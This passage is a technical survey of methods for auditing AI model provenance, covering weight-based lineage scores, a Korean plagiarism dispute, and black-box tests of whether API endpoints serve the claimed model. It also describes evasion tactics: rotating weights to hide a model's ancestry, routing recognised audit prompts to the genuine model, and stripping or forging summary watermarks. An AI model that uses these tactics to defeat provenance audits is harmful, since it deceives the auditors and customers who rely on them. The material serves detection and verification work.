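$$R = M - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the width of the model and $\mathrm{tr}(M)$, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. In the example the trace is 9 and $d$ is 2, so

$$R = \begin{pmatrix}-3.5&2\\5&3.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose fine-tuning changes the 4 in $W_{in}$ to 4.2. The new remainder has −3.6 and 3.6 on its diagonal, and its cosine with the old one is 0.9999. Now take two unrelated models whose branch products happen to be

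$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix}5&1\\0&5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix}5&0\\1&5\end{pmatrix}$$

Their cosine is 50/51, or 0.98, entirely because of the diagonals. After the subtraction it is 0.

In a full model the auditor calculates $R$ for every block and scales it to length 1, which gives a signature $\phi$. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ between the blocks of models $A$ and $B$ with the highest total similarity. The lineage score is the average cosine over the $L$ paired blocks:

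$$\mathcal{L}(A,B) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\langle \phi_\ell^{A},\, \phi_{\pi(\ell)}^{B}\right\rangle$$

The auditor still needs a threshold score above which a model counts as related to the reference model. To set it, Thakur and Khoury score the reference model against models of the same architecture that other teams trained independently, and take the highest of those scores.

### Scores for known relatives

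Thakur and Khoury ran their main language-model test on eight small models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each had about 30 million weights and was trained on short children's stories. They modified every model in several ways, used five of the eight resulting families for calibration and development, and reported results for the other three.

| Compared with the original model | Pairs | Mean score | Lowest score |
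|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| LoRA correction merged into the weights | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Fine-tuned for one pass over the data | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned, with 30% to 70% of weights set to zero | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled student, trained from fresh weights | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Independently trained model | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

No unrelated model scored above 0.004, so any threshold between that and 0.855 separates the groups. But the same team trained all eight models on the same data, and the fine-tuning was light.

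A second test used public models with 7 billion weights or slightly fewer. Against the base version of Meta's Llama-2-7B, the chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another chat model built from Llama weights, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on code, scored only 0.336. Seven models that other teams had trained from scratch with the same architecture all scored below 0.001. Thakur and Khoury write that all seven scored below 0.00005, but their table gives 0.0004 for one of them, OpenLLaMA. The discrepancy doesn't matter here because CodeLlama's score is still more than 800 times OpenLLaMA's.

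CodeLlama was retrained from Llama but scores only 0.336, so an auditor should not assume that any score below 0.5 means two models are unrelated. The score also does not mean that CodeLlama kept a third of Llama's weights. In separate tests on small networks, copying some blocks from one model into another, or averaging two models, also produced intermediate scores. An intermediate score can therefore come from long retraining of a whole model, partial copying or averaging, and the score alone does not show which.

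The threshold also has to be set for the architecture being tested. In very small networks, 48 numbers wide, unrelated pairs scored up to 0.20. This was 50 times the highest score for unrelated pairs of small GPT-2 models, which are 384 wide. The difference is probably partly because random directions tend to be closer to perpendicular in a space with more dimensions.

### Distillation copies answers, not weights

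The distilled students in the table scored no higher than unrelated models, as expected, because they started from fresh random weights. Bin Adil and Aamir state more generally that no comparison of weights can detect this kind of distillation.

However, the experiment is weak evidence about close imitation. The three students chose the same most likely next token as their teachers 79% of the time, only 1.4 percentage points more often than models trained independently on the same stories. The conclusion that distillation leaves no shared weights is supported more by the fact that the students started from fresh weights than by their results.

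In practice, a "distilled" model is often made by fine-tuning an existing model. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models by fine-tuning Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own R1. A weight check should therefore link them to Llama or Qwen, even though their name and much of their training material come from DeepSeek. Comparing weights will not reveal a breach of a licence that forbids training on a model's outputs.

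### Limits of a lineage score

The auditor needs the complete weights of both models, which rules out any model available only through an endpoint. The two models must also have the same depth and width, so the method cannot score SOLAR-10.7B against Mistral-7B, even though Upstage built SOLAR directly from Mistral by expanding it from 32 layers to 48. The public language models that Thakur and Khoury tested are all dense, meaning that every token passes through all the weights. Many of the largest open models instead use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many alternative sub-networks that an auditor would also have to match between the two models.

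Calibration requires independent models of the same architecture, which are scarce because each needs its own expensive training run. If the suspect scores higher than all $n$ independent models, the p-value (the chance of such a result for an unrelated model) is at most $1/(n+1)$. For Llama-2, with seven independent models, that is 1 in 8. Reaching a 1% level would take 99 independent models. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is much more persuasive than a p-value of 1 in 8, but that is a judgement based on the size of the gap, not a measured false positive rate. Comparing more descendants of the same few models does not help, because they are not independent of one another.

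The score is symmetric, so other evidence, such as release dates, is needed to show which model descends from the other. *Witness Overlap* (2026) tries to determine this within a model family by comparing a suspected child with other members.

A thief can also try to hide a stolen model's ancestry. Thakur and Khoury attacked their own method on small networks by adjusting the weights to lower the score while keeping the outputs similar. Lowering the score to that of an unrelated model raised the network's error by 1.5%, which many thieves would accept. Pushing it clearly below that level raised the error by 12%. The experiment doesn't show how much the attack would increase a large language model's error.

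Rotation may be an even easier disguise. The blocks of a model pass one another a list of $d$ numbers, and a thief can rotate the coordinates of that list throughout the model. This changes $M$ to $QMQ^{\top}$, which has the same trace but a scrambled remainder. In Llama-type models, each block first multiplies the $d$ numbers by learned scales, one for each coordinate. The scales come immediately before a weight matrix, so the thief can multiply them into the matrix, set them all to 1 and then rotate without changing the outputs. Some quantisation methods already do this to make weights easier to round. Thakur and Khoury therefore seem too optimistic when they argue that the scales would cause rotation to alter the outputs.

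### Sampling the weights and abstaining

Bin Adil and Aamir built their tool, modelDNA, for models that anyone can download, and designed it with the risk of a false accusation in mind. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. It takes 32 runs of 16,384 weights from each large matrix. The positions depend on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool samples two models of the same shape in the same places and can compare the samples directly. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, which would fail any hash check against the original, had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original in these samples, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

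The tool combines this cosine with three other measurements: how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, the small vectors of scales and biases, and the largest singular values of some matrices. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Rotating the coordinates does not change them, so Bin Adil and Aamir rely on them when direct comparison fails.

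A statistical model turns the four measurements into a probability. The tool reports a match at 0.90 or above and labels anything between 0.50 and 0.90 as unresolved. If it cannot compute a measurement, it uses the average value from unrelated models instead, so that missing data does not count as evidence of descent.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent, and on 107 pairs from different families. Every true parent ranked first, with a probability of at least 0.94, and no unrelated pair reached 0.90. They describe the unresolved band as empty in this test, but their results put the highest-scoring unrelated pair at 0.66, which is inside the band. An auditor who took "unresolved" as a sign that the models were related would have been wrong about that pair. They also warn that the ranking of candidates is more reliable than the exact probabilities,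 because they fitted the probabilities on artificial models.

Some of the labels can also mislead. For SOLAR-10.7B, an expanded descendant of Mistral, the tool returned "no match" with a note about the different number of layers. Bin Adil and Aamir count this as an honest abstention, but a reader who saw only the label would wrongly conclude that the models were unrelated. The tool also identified the correct parent of a very light fine-tune of Llama-2 but mislabelled the model a "quantised copy", because its cosine with the parent was 0.9998.

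Sampling at fixed positions has another use. Most merging methods mix the parents' weights in fixed proportions, at least approximately, so the sampled weights $y$ of a merged model are close to the same mixture of the parents' samples $x_i$:

$$y \approx \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

The parents usually descend from one base model and are nearly identical, which makes an ordinary fit for the proportions $\alpha_i$ unstable. Requiring the proportions to add up to 1 lets the tool work with the differences between the parents, which are much easier to tell apart. For Monarch-7B, whose author published the recipe as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291.

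However, the auditor has to supply the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool only the grandparents of a related model, AlphaMonarch-7B, it assigned one of them a weight of 0.44, which reflected distant ancestry rather than a recipe anyone had used to make the model.

### The same maker or the same weights

*Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) uses a broader idea of kinship, sorting pairs of models into those with a shared base, those from the same series, and those with independent origins. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, for example, differ in size but belong to the same series because they have the same maker and a similar design and training process. If the maker trained each from its own random weights, the two would be unrelated by Thakur and Khoury's definition.

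For each weight matrix, Chen and colleagues compute the "spectral energy" from the singular values $\sigma_i$:

$$t(W) = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The method tracks this number from the first layer to the last and correlates the resulting curves for two models, stretching the shorter curve if the models differ in depth. Across more than 110 pairs, the correlation separated the three groups better than older methods. Pairs of one Qwen2.5 and one Qwen3 model had an average correlation of 0.479, between the averages for independent and same-series pairs. A moderately high correlation can therefore reflect a company's design and training habits, even if no weights were copied.

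This measure is closer to earlier ones than its spectral language implies. The sum of the squared singular values equals the sum of the squared weights, so $t(W)$ measures the overall magnitude of the matrix's weights. Since weights average close to zero, it is nearly proportional to their standard deviation, which an older method tracked from layer to layer. The improvement probably comes from which matrices Chen and colleagues include and how they average them.

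Their other, more novel measure takes the 256 directions in which each matrix has the strongest effect and calculates how far they have turned between two models of the same architecture. A score of 1 means no turn. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of a small instruction dataset, the score was 0.976, and with the whole dataset it was 0.889. Between Qwen3-4B and its official instruction-tuned version it was only 0.208, although the older scores for that pair were all at least 0.998. An auditor who already knows that two models share a base can use this measure to estimate how heavily someone has retrained one of them.

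### Similarity that every model shares

A weight statistic is useful evidence of descent only if unrelated models score low on it. Thakur and Khoury tested whether the strength of the diagonal pattern alone could identify related pairs of models. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, so guessing gives 0.5. The diagonal pattern got 0.417, slightly worse than guessing, because every trained model in the test had it.

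Without subtracting the identity part, the cosine of whole branch products averaged 0.027 for independent GPT-2 models, compared with 0.0015 after the subtraction. Both versions separated related from unrelated pairs perfectly in this test. By the reported figures, the identity part makes up only about 2% of the squared entries of these products, so there was little to remove. Leaving the shared part in can ruin the comparison when it is most of the total, as in the example with 5s on the diagonal.

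This happened in public in January 2026. Upstage was one of five teams in a South Korean government programme that required companies to train their models from scratch, and one team was about to be eliminated. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko Seok-hyun, head of Sionic AI, alleged on 1 January that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from China's Zhipu AI. His evidence was a similarity of up to 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, the learned scales that each block applies to its inputs.

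These scales are nearly all positive and tend to cluster around a common value, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. Suppose two models have unrelated scales, both with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The average product of two matching entries is 0.25 and the average squared entry is 0.26, so the cosine is 0.25/0.26, or 0.96. An auditor should therefore expect a figure like 96.8% even from unrelated models.

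Upstage replied on 2 January with a public session for about 70 people from industry and government. DigitalToday, a Korean technology outlet, reports that chief executive Kim Sunghoon presented training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). He also pointed out that the disputed numbers made up about 0.0004% of the model. DigitalToday also reported that Ko apologised the next day for going public without checking the basis of his claim more rigorously.

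His company, Sionic AI, then corrected its own method in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which subtracts the mean from each list of scales before taking the cosine, much as Thakur and Khoury subtract the identity part. In the layer where Solar and GLM looked most alike, the cosine fell from 0.99 to 0.02. Comparing Phi-3.5-MoE, an independent Microsoft model, with either Solar or GLM gave almost the same two figures. The cosine between GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, which its makers openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, stayed at about 1.0 after the subtraction.

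Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for layers in different positions. A copied model should show a much larger gap. Sionic AI still concludes that LayerNorm weights alone are not enough to decide whether one model derives from another, which is fair because they are such a small part of the model. The corrected figures remove the evidence for copying, and Upstage's logs and checkpoints are the positive evidence that it trained Solar from scratch.

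The same problem can affect methods that run the models. *FNF* (2026) reports that CKA, a common measure of how similarly two networks represent the same inputs, gives high scores even to clearly unrelated language models.

In July 2025 an anonymous group compared how the spread of the attention weights varied across the layers of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and found a correlation of 0.927. Bin Adil and Aamir, who recount the case, give a range of roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated pairs, which makes 0.927 look suspicious. But Chen and colleagues tested the same kind of statistic and found that scores for independent and same-series pairs overlapped substantially, so the correlation is weaker evidence than that range suggests. Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's, the group's analysis disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party was able to rerun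 it.

If nobody outside the company has the weights, a dispute over a model's ancestry has to rely on its behaviour. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that answers from Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own proprietary model, matched those from an open Qwen3 model as closely as two deployments of the same model typically match each other. Writer could be serving Qwen weights or a model that closely imitates Qwen, and the answers alone do not establish which. *DistDNA* (2026), which also describes a way to recognise models by their answers, warns that a claim of copied weights or shared ancestry needs evidence beyond similar responses, such as documentation or a comparison of the weights.

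## Checking the behaviour from outside

An auditor without access to the weights has to send prompts to the endpoint and study the responses. Every provider returns text, some also return token probabilities, and a few might agree to help with the audit. More access lets the auditor detect smaller differences, but fewer providers offer that access.

Some of the methods are recognition tests and others are equality tests. A recognition test finds the known model whose answers are most similar to the endpoint's. It relies on a behavioural fingerprint, a pattern in a model's outputs used to recognise the model without seeing its weights. A good fingerprint still works after a new system prompt or light fine-tuning, so designers try to make it insensitive to small changes. An equality test is meant to detect those changes, by checking whether the endpoint's answers follow the same distribution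 as a reference model's. A recognition test can therefore correctly identify a 4-bit copy of Llama as Llama while an equality test against the full-precision original rejects it.

### Asking the model its name

The easiest check is to ask the endpoint which model it is. This needs no reference model, but the answer is almost worthless as evidence. Of the 42 models studied in *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), only a few correctly gave their name or origin, and only Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 gave its exact version. Upstage's SOLAR-10.7B identified itself as GPT-3, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini as GPT-4, and OpenChat 3.5 as ChatGPT. Such errors usually occur because the developer trained the model on other models' output, most often OpenAI's.

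A genuine copy of SOLAR gives the wrong name for itself, so a wrong name is not a sign of substitution. The right name doesn't prove that the model is genuine either, because one line in the system prompt can supply it.

### Recognising a model from its answers

A text classifier is a separate model trained to identify which language model wrote a passage. The auditor collects answers from every candidate, labels them by source, trains the classifier on them and runs it on the endpoint's answers. The result shows only which of those candidates an answer most resembles.

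*One Token Is Enough* cites earlier work in which classifiers identified, with 97% accuracy, which of five different models had written an answer. But when Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a model's answers from those of its quantised version, accuracy was near 50%, no better than guessing.

The two sets of answers could still have different distributions, because a classifier that judges one answer at a time can miss a small, consistent difference. A classifier that is right 52% of the time would be useless on a single answer, but over 10,000 answers it would be right about 5,200 times, four standard deviations above the 5,000 expected from guessing. Equality tests therefore pool many answers.

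Pasquini and colleagues designed their tool, LLMmap, to get more information from each answer by choosing its questions carefully. They looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that any one model answers similarly under different system prompts and sampling settings. Their candidates included questions about who made the model, harmful requests (which models refuse in characteristic wording), ethical questions and sentences that mix languages. They used a search to select eight that worked well together from about 50 candidates.

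The tool converts each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network combines the eight lists into one signature for the endpoint. The tool then finds the closest signature in a database of known models. The user can add a model by storing its signature, without retraining the network.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the tool with system prompts and settings that they had kept out of its training. The version with a fixed list of 42 models was right 95% of the time, but it always returns a name from that list, even if the endpoint runs another model. The database version was right 91% of the time for models used in training and 81% for models added afterwards, which is the more realistic case for an auditor. An additional classifier for the database version, which detects unknown models, was right about 82% of the time.

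A match means that the endpoint's answers look more like the claimed model's than like those of any other model in the database, but it doesn't prove that the endpoint runs the claimed model. LLMmap identified Llama-3-70B-Instruct correctly only about 85% of the time, mainly because it confused the model with close relatives such as Smaug-Llama-3-70B, a fine-tuned version. It can also fail to connect a derived model to its parent. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested LLMmap on 22 derived models, and LLMmap ranked the right parent first for 5 of them and in the top three for 11.

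*One Token Is Enough* describes a test that uses only one-word answers. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, a language model gives some numbers more often than others, and which numbers are most common varies between models. The study used ten tasks of this kind in four languages, which makes 40 combinations. In the median combination, the most common answer made up 71% of the samples. The auditor asks each question repeatedly and measures how far the distribution of answers is from one collected at a trusted endpoint. If the distance is below a threshold, the auditor accepts the claimed identity. With the threshold set so that the false positive and false negative rates were equal, both were 7.3%. With only eight combinations, or about 120 one-word answers, both were 10.6%.

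An auditor should probably expect a false positive rate above 7.3%, because that figure comes from comparing two halves of the samples collected for one model, whereas an auditor compares two separate deployments. When the study compared different providers of the same model, 10 of 34 pairs were so far apart that the test would classify them as different models. Some of those providers may really have been serving something else, but the distances alone are not enough to tell how many. The study also excluded models that always reason before answering, because the hidden reasoning comes between the question and the one-word choice.

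### Exact answers and benchmark scores

An auditor testing equality might start by switching off random sampling, but a mismatch in the outputs would not be evidence of substitution. With this setting, called greedy decoding, the inference software always takes the most likely token, so the same weights should in principle give the same text every time. In practice, rounding can change a single token, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text. Cai and colleagues compared greedy outputs across services that offered the same model and never found an exact match.

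A tester can also run a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and compare the endpoint's score with the reference model's. A large drop would expose a much weaker substitute. But Cai and colleagues found that scores hardly changed when they quantised models to FP8, an 8-bit format. An equal score shows only that the endpoint is about as capable as the reference on those questions.

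The average score also discards information. If quantisation makes a model fail five questions it used to pass and pass five it used to fail, the score stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy question by question, using 100 algebra questions and ten answers to each. The method was tested on 290 altered versions of five small models, some with only tiny changes. It separated altered models from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.878, but each test uses about 210,000 input tokens.

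### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, avoid the need for correct answers by comparing the texts themselves. The auditor gives the same prompts to the reference model, whose output distribution is $P$, and to the endpoint, whose distribution is $Q$. A kernel $k(y,y')$ measures how similar two answers are. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the similarity within each set of answers with the similarity between the sets:

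$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over random draws. If the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the MMD is 0. Gao and colleagues got the best results with the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two answers of up to $L$ tokens have the same token:

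$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour and a fruit, and the auditor collects four answers from each side:

| Reference model | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| red apple | green pear |
| red apple | green pear |
| red grape | green apple |
| green apple | yellow pear |

The six pairs of reference answers have 6 matching words in total, an average of 1 per pair. The endpoint's six pairs also average 1. The 16 pairs made of one answer from each side have 6 matching words in total, an average of 0.375. The estimated MMD is $1 + 1 - 2 \times 0.375 = 1.25$.

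A permutation test shows whether 1.25 is larger than chance would be likely to produce. If the endpoint really serves the reference model, it makes no difference which answers carry which label. The auditor can therefore pool the eight answers, split them into two groups of four in every possible way and recalculate the MMD each time. Of the 70 splits, 8 give 1.25 or more, so the p-value is 8/70, or 0.11. At the usual 5% level the auditor cannot reject equality, even though the two lists look different, because four answers a side are too few. With larger samples there are too many splits to list, so the auditor tries a random selection of them.

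The reference can be any trusted source of samples. An auditor without the weights can use the developer's own endpoint. To check whether an endpoint has changed, the auditor can use answers saved from it a month earlier.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on quantised and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark slightly biases the choice of tokens so the provider can later recognise the text.) They used 25 prompts from Wikipedia passages and an average of ten answers per prompt. The median power, meaning the share of altered models that the test detected, was 77.4% at a 5% false positive rate. But power varied greatly between models. The test detected 8-bit quantisation 79% of the time in Llama-3 8B, but only 8% of the time in Llama-3.1 8B, barely more than the false positive rate. It detected 4-bit quantisation in Gemma-2 9B 12% of the time. A pass is therefore weak evidence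 unless the auditor has measured the test's power on that model.

Fine-tuning was easier to detect. After a single pass over 1,000 training examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

The test is much weaker if the provider uses a different model for only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues found that it lost its power to detect a quantised model when only a fifth of the samples came from that model. The difference between the two distributions is proportional to the substituted share $q$, but the MMD is a squared distance, so it is proportional to $q^2$. At $q = 0.2$, the MMD is only 4% of its value under full substitution.

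In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as different only if it failed the test against both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, and 11 endpoints did. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity may still have been running the correct weights at a lower temperature, which would also explain why its answers varied less than the reference model's.

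Together AI's endpoints passed every test, although the company had disclosed that it used quantisation, so a pass did not guarantee full precision. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper declares this and reports that the company did not see the results before publication.)

The Hamming kernel also misses some differences, because its MMD depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose a reference model answers "red apple" half the time and "green pear" the other half, while an endpoint answers "red pear" and "green apple" equally often. The two never give the same answer, yet the MMD is exactly 0. *AgentProv* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing which software tool a model chooses from a few options in a fixed situation. Its kernel counts two choices as similar only if they are identical, so with enough samples it can detect any difference in how often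 the model picks each tool.

### The Rank-Based Uniformity Test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. The auditor must also run the claimed model locally and read its token probabilities, which limits the test to open-weight models.

For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the endpoint and 100 from the local reference model, then scores all 101 by how predictable they are under the reference model. At each position, the token that the reference model rates most likely has rank 1, the next has rank 2 and so on. An answer's score is the average natural logarithm of its tokens' ranks. For example, an answer whose three tokens have ranks 1, 1 and 3 scores $(0 + 0 + 1.10)/3$, or 0.37.

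The auditor then works out where the endpoint's answer falls among the 100 reference answers. If 62 of them have lower scores and none are tied, its percentile is $r = 0.62$. If the endpoint serves the reference model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the percentiles from many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A substitute that often picks tokens the reference model considers unlikely will produce too many percentiles near 1. To measure the unevenness over $n$ prompts, the auditor sorts the percentiles from lowest, $r_{(1)}$, to highest, $r_{(n)}$, and calculates the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

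$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_{(i)} - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

The fraction in brackets is where the $i$-th percentile would fall if they were perfectly even. A large $\omega^2$ is evidence against equality.

Zhu and colleagues compared this test with MMD, giving each test 100 answers from the endpoint. They varied the share of answers coming from a quantised substitute between 0% and 100%, and averaged each test's power over that range. With a 5% false positive rate, a test that could not tell the two models apart would have an average power of about 0.05.

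| Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test did better on all three 4-bit models, though the difference was small for Llama. Neither test detected 8-bit quantisation well. For Mistral and Gemma, the rank-based test was no more likely to reject an 8-bit substitute than an honest endpoint.

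The test detected hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules with an average power of 0.86 to 0.90, compared with 0.75 to 0.82 for MMD. These prompts left the weights unchanged, so a hash check would not have detected them. The test also detected LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass over the data, and it was better than MMD at detecting replacement by a different model.

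On live endpoints the two tests usually agreed. The exception was Mistral-7B served by Hugging Face, where MMD rejected the endpoint in every trial and the rank-based test rejected it in 19%. Zhu and colleagues found that the service was dropping the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position and ruined the Hamming comparison that MMD used. After they put the space back, MMD rejected the endpoint in 21% of trials.

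Both tests can show that an endpoint's answers differ from those of one reference deployment, but not why. They compare distributions, whereas seeded recomputation requires the auditor's reference model to use the same random seed as the provider, as *DiFR* (2025) explains.

### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers do not all serve a model in the same way, so comparing them with a single reference deployment can make some of them look dishonest. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests an endpoint against a set of acceptable configurations with different temperatures, repetition penalties, default system prompts and precisions. The endpoint fails only if its answers are too unusual for every configuration.

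This tolerance makes substitution harder to detect. When the company recalibrated its own versions of the rank-based test and MMD in this way, neither could detect from 200 requests that a provider was diverting 10% of requests to another model.

It proposes looking instead for individual answers that are unusual for the claimed model. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The auditor runs the claimed model locally, adds up the surprisal of each answer's tokens, and compares the total with what that model would produce on average. An answer's score is the number of standard deviations between the two. If the expected total is 24 with a standard deviation of 6, an answer with a total of 45 scores 3.5. Before counting unusual answers, the auditor adjusts the temperature used for scoring until the batch's scores are centred on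 zero. An honest provider's unusual settings tend to shift all the scores together, and the adjustment removes most of that shift. A substitute model used for one request in ten still leaves a few answers more than 3 standard deviations from the expected total. The auditor compares the number of these answers with the most that the acceptable configurations normally produce.

On 26 honest endpoints serving models from Google and Alibaba, the test's highest false positive rate was 6.9%. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test conditions. With default settings and longer answers, it never detected an older Qwen model standing in for the current one when the older model's answers came from the developer's own platform. Doubling the number of requests did not help. When the older model's answers came from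 an outside provider, the test detected the substitution 69% of the time.

The 6.9% applies only to endpoints that the study classed as "plain honest". It separately analysed providers that used 4-bit formats, added their own system prompt or ignored the requested temperature. An auditor who accepts these practices would need to add them to the set of configurations and remeasure the false positive rate.

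### Prompts that a provider can recognise

All these error rates apply only if the provider treats the auditor's requests like anyone else's. A dishonest provider can send any test prompt it recognises to the genuine model, so good results on fixed, published prompts are weak evidence of honesty. Benchmark questions are easy to recognise, and so are LLMmap's eight questions in their published wording. A prompt repeated ten times in a row also looks unusual, even if its text is ordinary.

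Providers can also monitor a model's answers and replace those that could identify it. Pasquini and colleagues simulated a provider that replaced answers naming a model or its maker, as well as refusals of harmful requests. LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. They recovered most of the lost accuracy by asking other kinds of question, but an auditor has to know that the provider is interfering before making that switch.

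A better approach is to use prompts that resemble normal traffic and to keep changing them. Zhu and colleagues take their prompts from real conversations and use each one once, but they have not tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. *One Token Is Enough* uses everyday questions that an auditor can keep rewording.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a model with newly generated factual questions near the limit of what it knows, where even its wrong answers can be repeatable and distinctive. The test detected all 155 substitutions tried and rejected none of 16 genuine endpoints. However, even a test that wrongly rejects 17% of genuine endpoints would reject none of 16 about one time in twenty. In the field, *KBF* rejected 7 of 28 endpoints.

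### Token log probabilities

Some providers return the text along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which are much more informative than the text alone. An auditor working only from text would need about 2,100 samples to estimate a token's probability of 0.30 to within about 0.01, but could get the number from a single response that includes log probabilities. Cai and colleagues also consider log-probability checks stronger than tests on text, where providers offer them.

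The numbers fluctuate between identical requests, partly because the other requests in a batch affect the rounding, so the auditor cannot simply check whether they are equal. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" several times, request one token of output, and average the log probability of each possible token. With $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ as the averages for token $i$ in two sets of responses, and $n$ tokens in all, the difference is

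$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

A permutation test shows whether $S$ is larger than the usual fluctuations would produce. Even a trivial prompt such as "x" works, because fine-tuning and quantisation slightly shift a model's probabilities on almost any input.

On the 290 altered models, the log-probability method had an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for the question-by-question benchmark and 0.670 for MMD. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning, probably because it changed the weights far less in the same number of steps. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with MMD and $332 with the benchmark.

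The main limitation is the availability of log probabilities. Only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned them. The provider also calculates these values itself, so a dishonest provider could return stored or invented ones.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the providers they contacted confirmed what had happened. Two said they could not share details, and two did not reply. The method can't distinguish a new model from new inference software. It also compared each endpoint with its own past, so it would have missed a substitute served from the first day. To check that an endpoint serves the claimed model, an auditor needs log probabilities from a trusted deployment of that model, preferably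 on the same hardware and software.

### Auditing through reasoning summaries

Many hosted models now show a short summary of their reasoning next to the answer. In October 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues proposed hiding a mark in this summary (*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*). Unlike the other methods, this one requires the provider's cooperation.

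Before deployment, the auditor uses a secret key to choose a set of words for each model, covering about 30% of its vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small LoRA adapter that makes the model use those words more often in its summaries. The provider switches on the adapter only for the summary, not for the answer. Later, the auditor needs only the summary, the claimed model's name and the key to check whether the chosen words appear as often as they should.

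Zhang and colleagues tested this method on four models with between 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. With a false positive rate of 1%, it detected an average of 99.9% of substitutions on mathematics questions, 97.5% on general questions and 100% on programming questions. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%.

For three of the four models, the method detected quantisation from 16-bit to 8-bit weights more than 90% of the time. For the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rate was 4% on programming questions and 45% on general ones. The training included an optional step designed to make quantisation easier to detect, so these results do not show how much an ordinary summary would reveal.

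The mark can also be removed or copied. Translating the summaries into a second language and back reduced average detection on mathematics questions from nearly 100% to 79%. A provider that trained a substitute model on marked summaries got up to 63% of its forgeries accepted.

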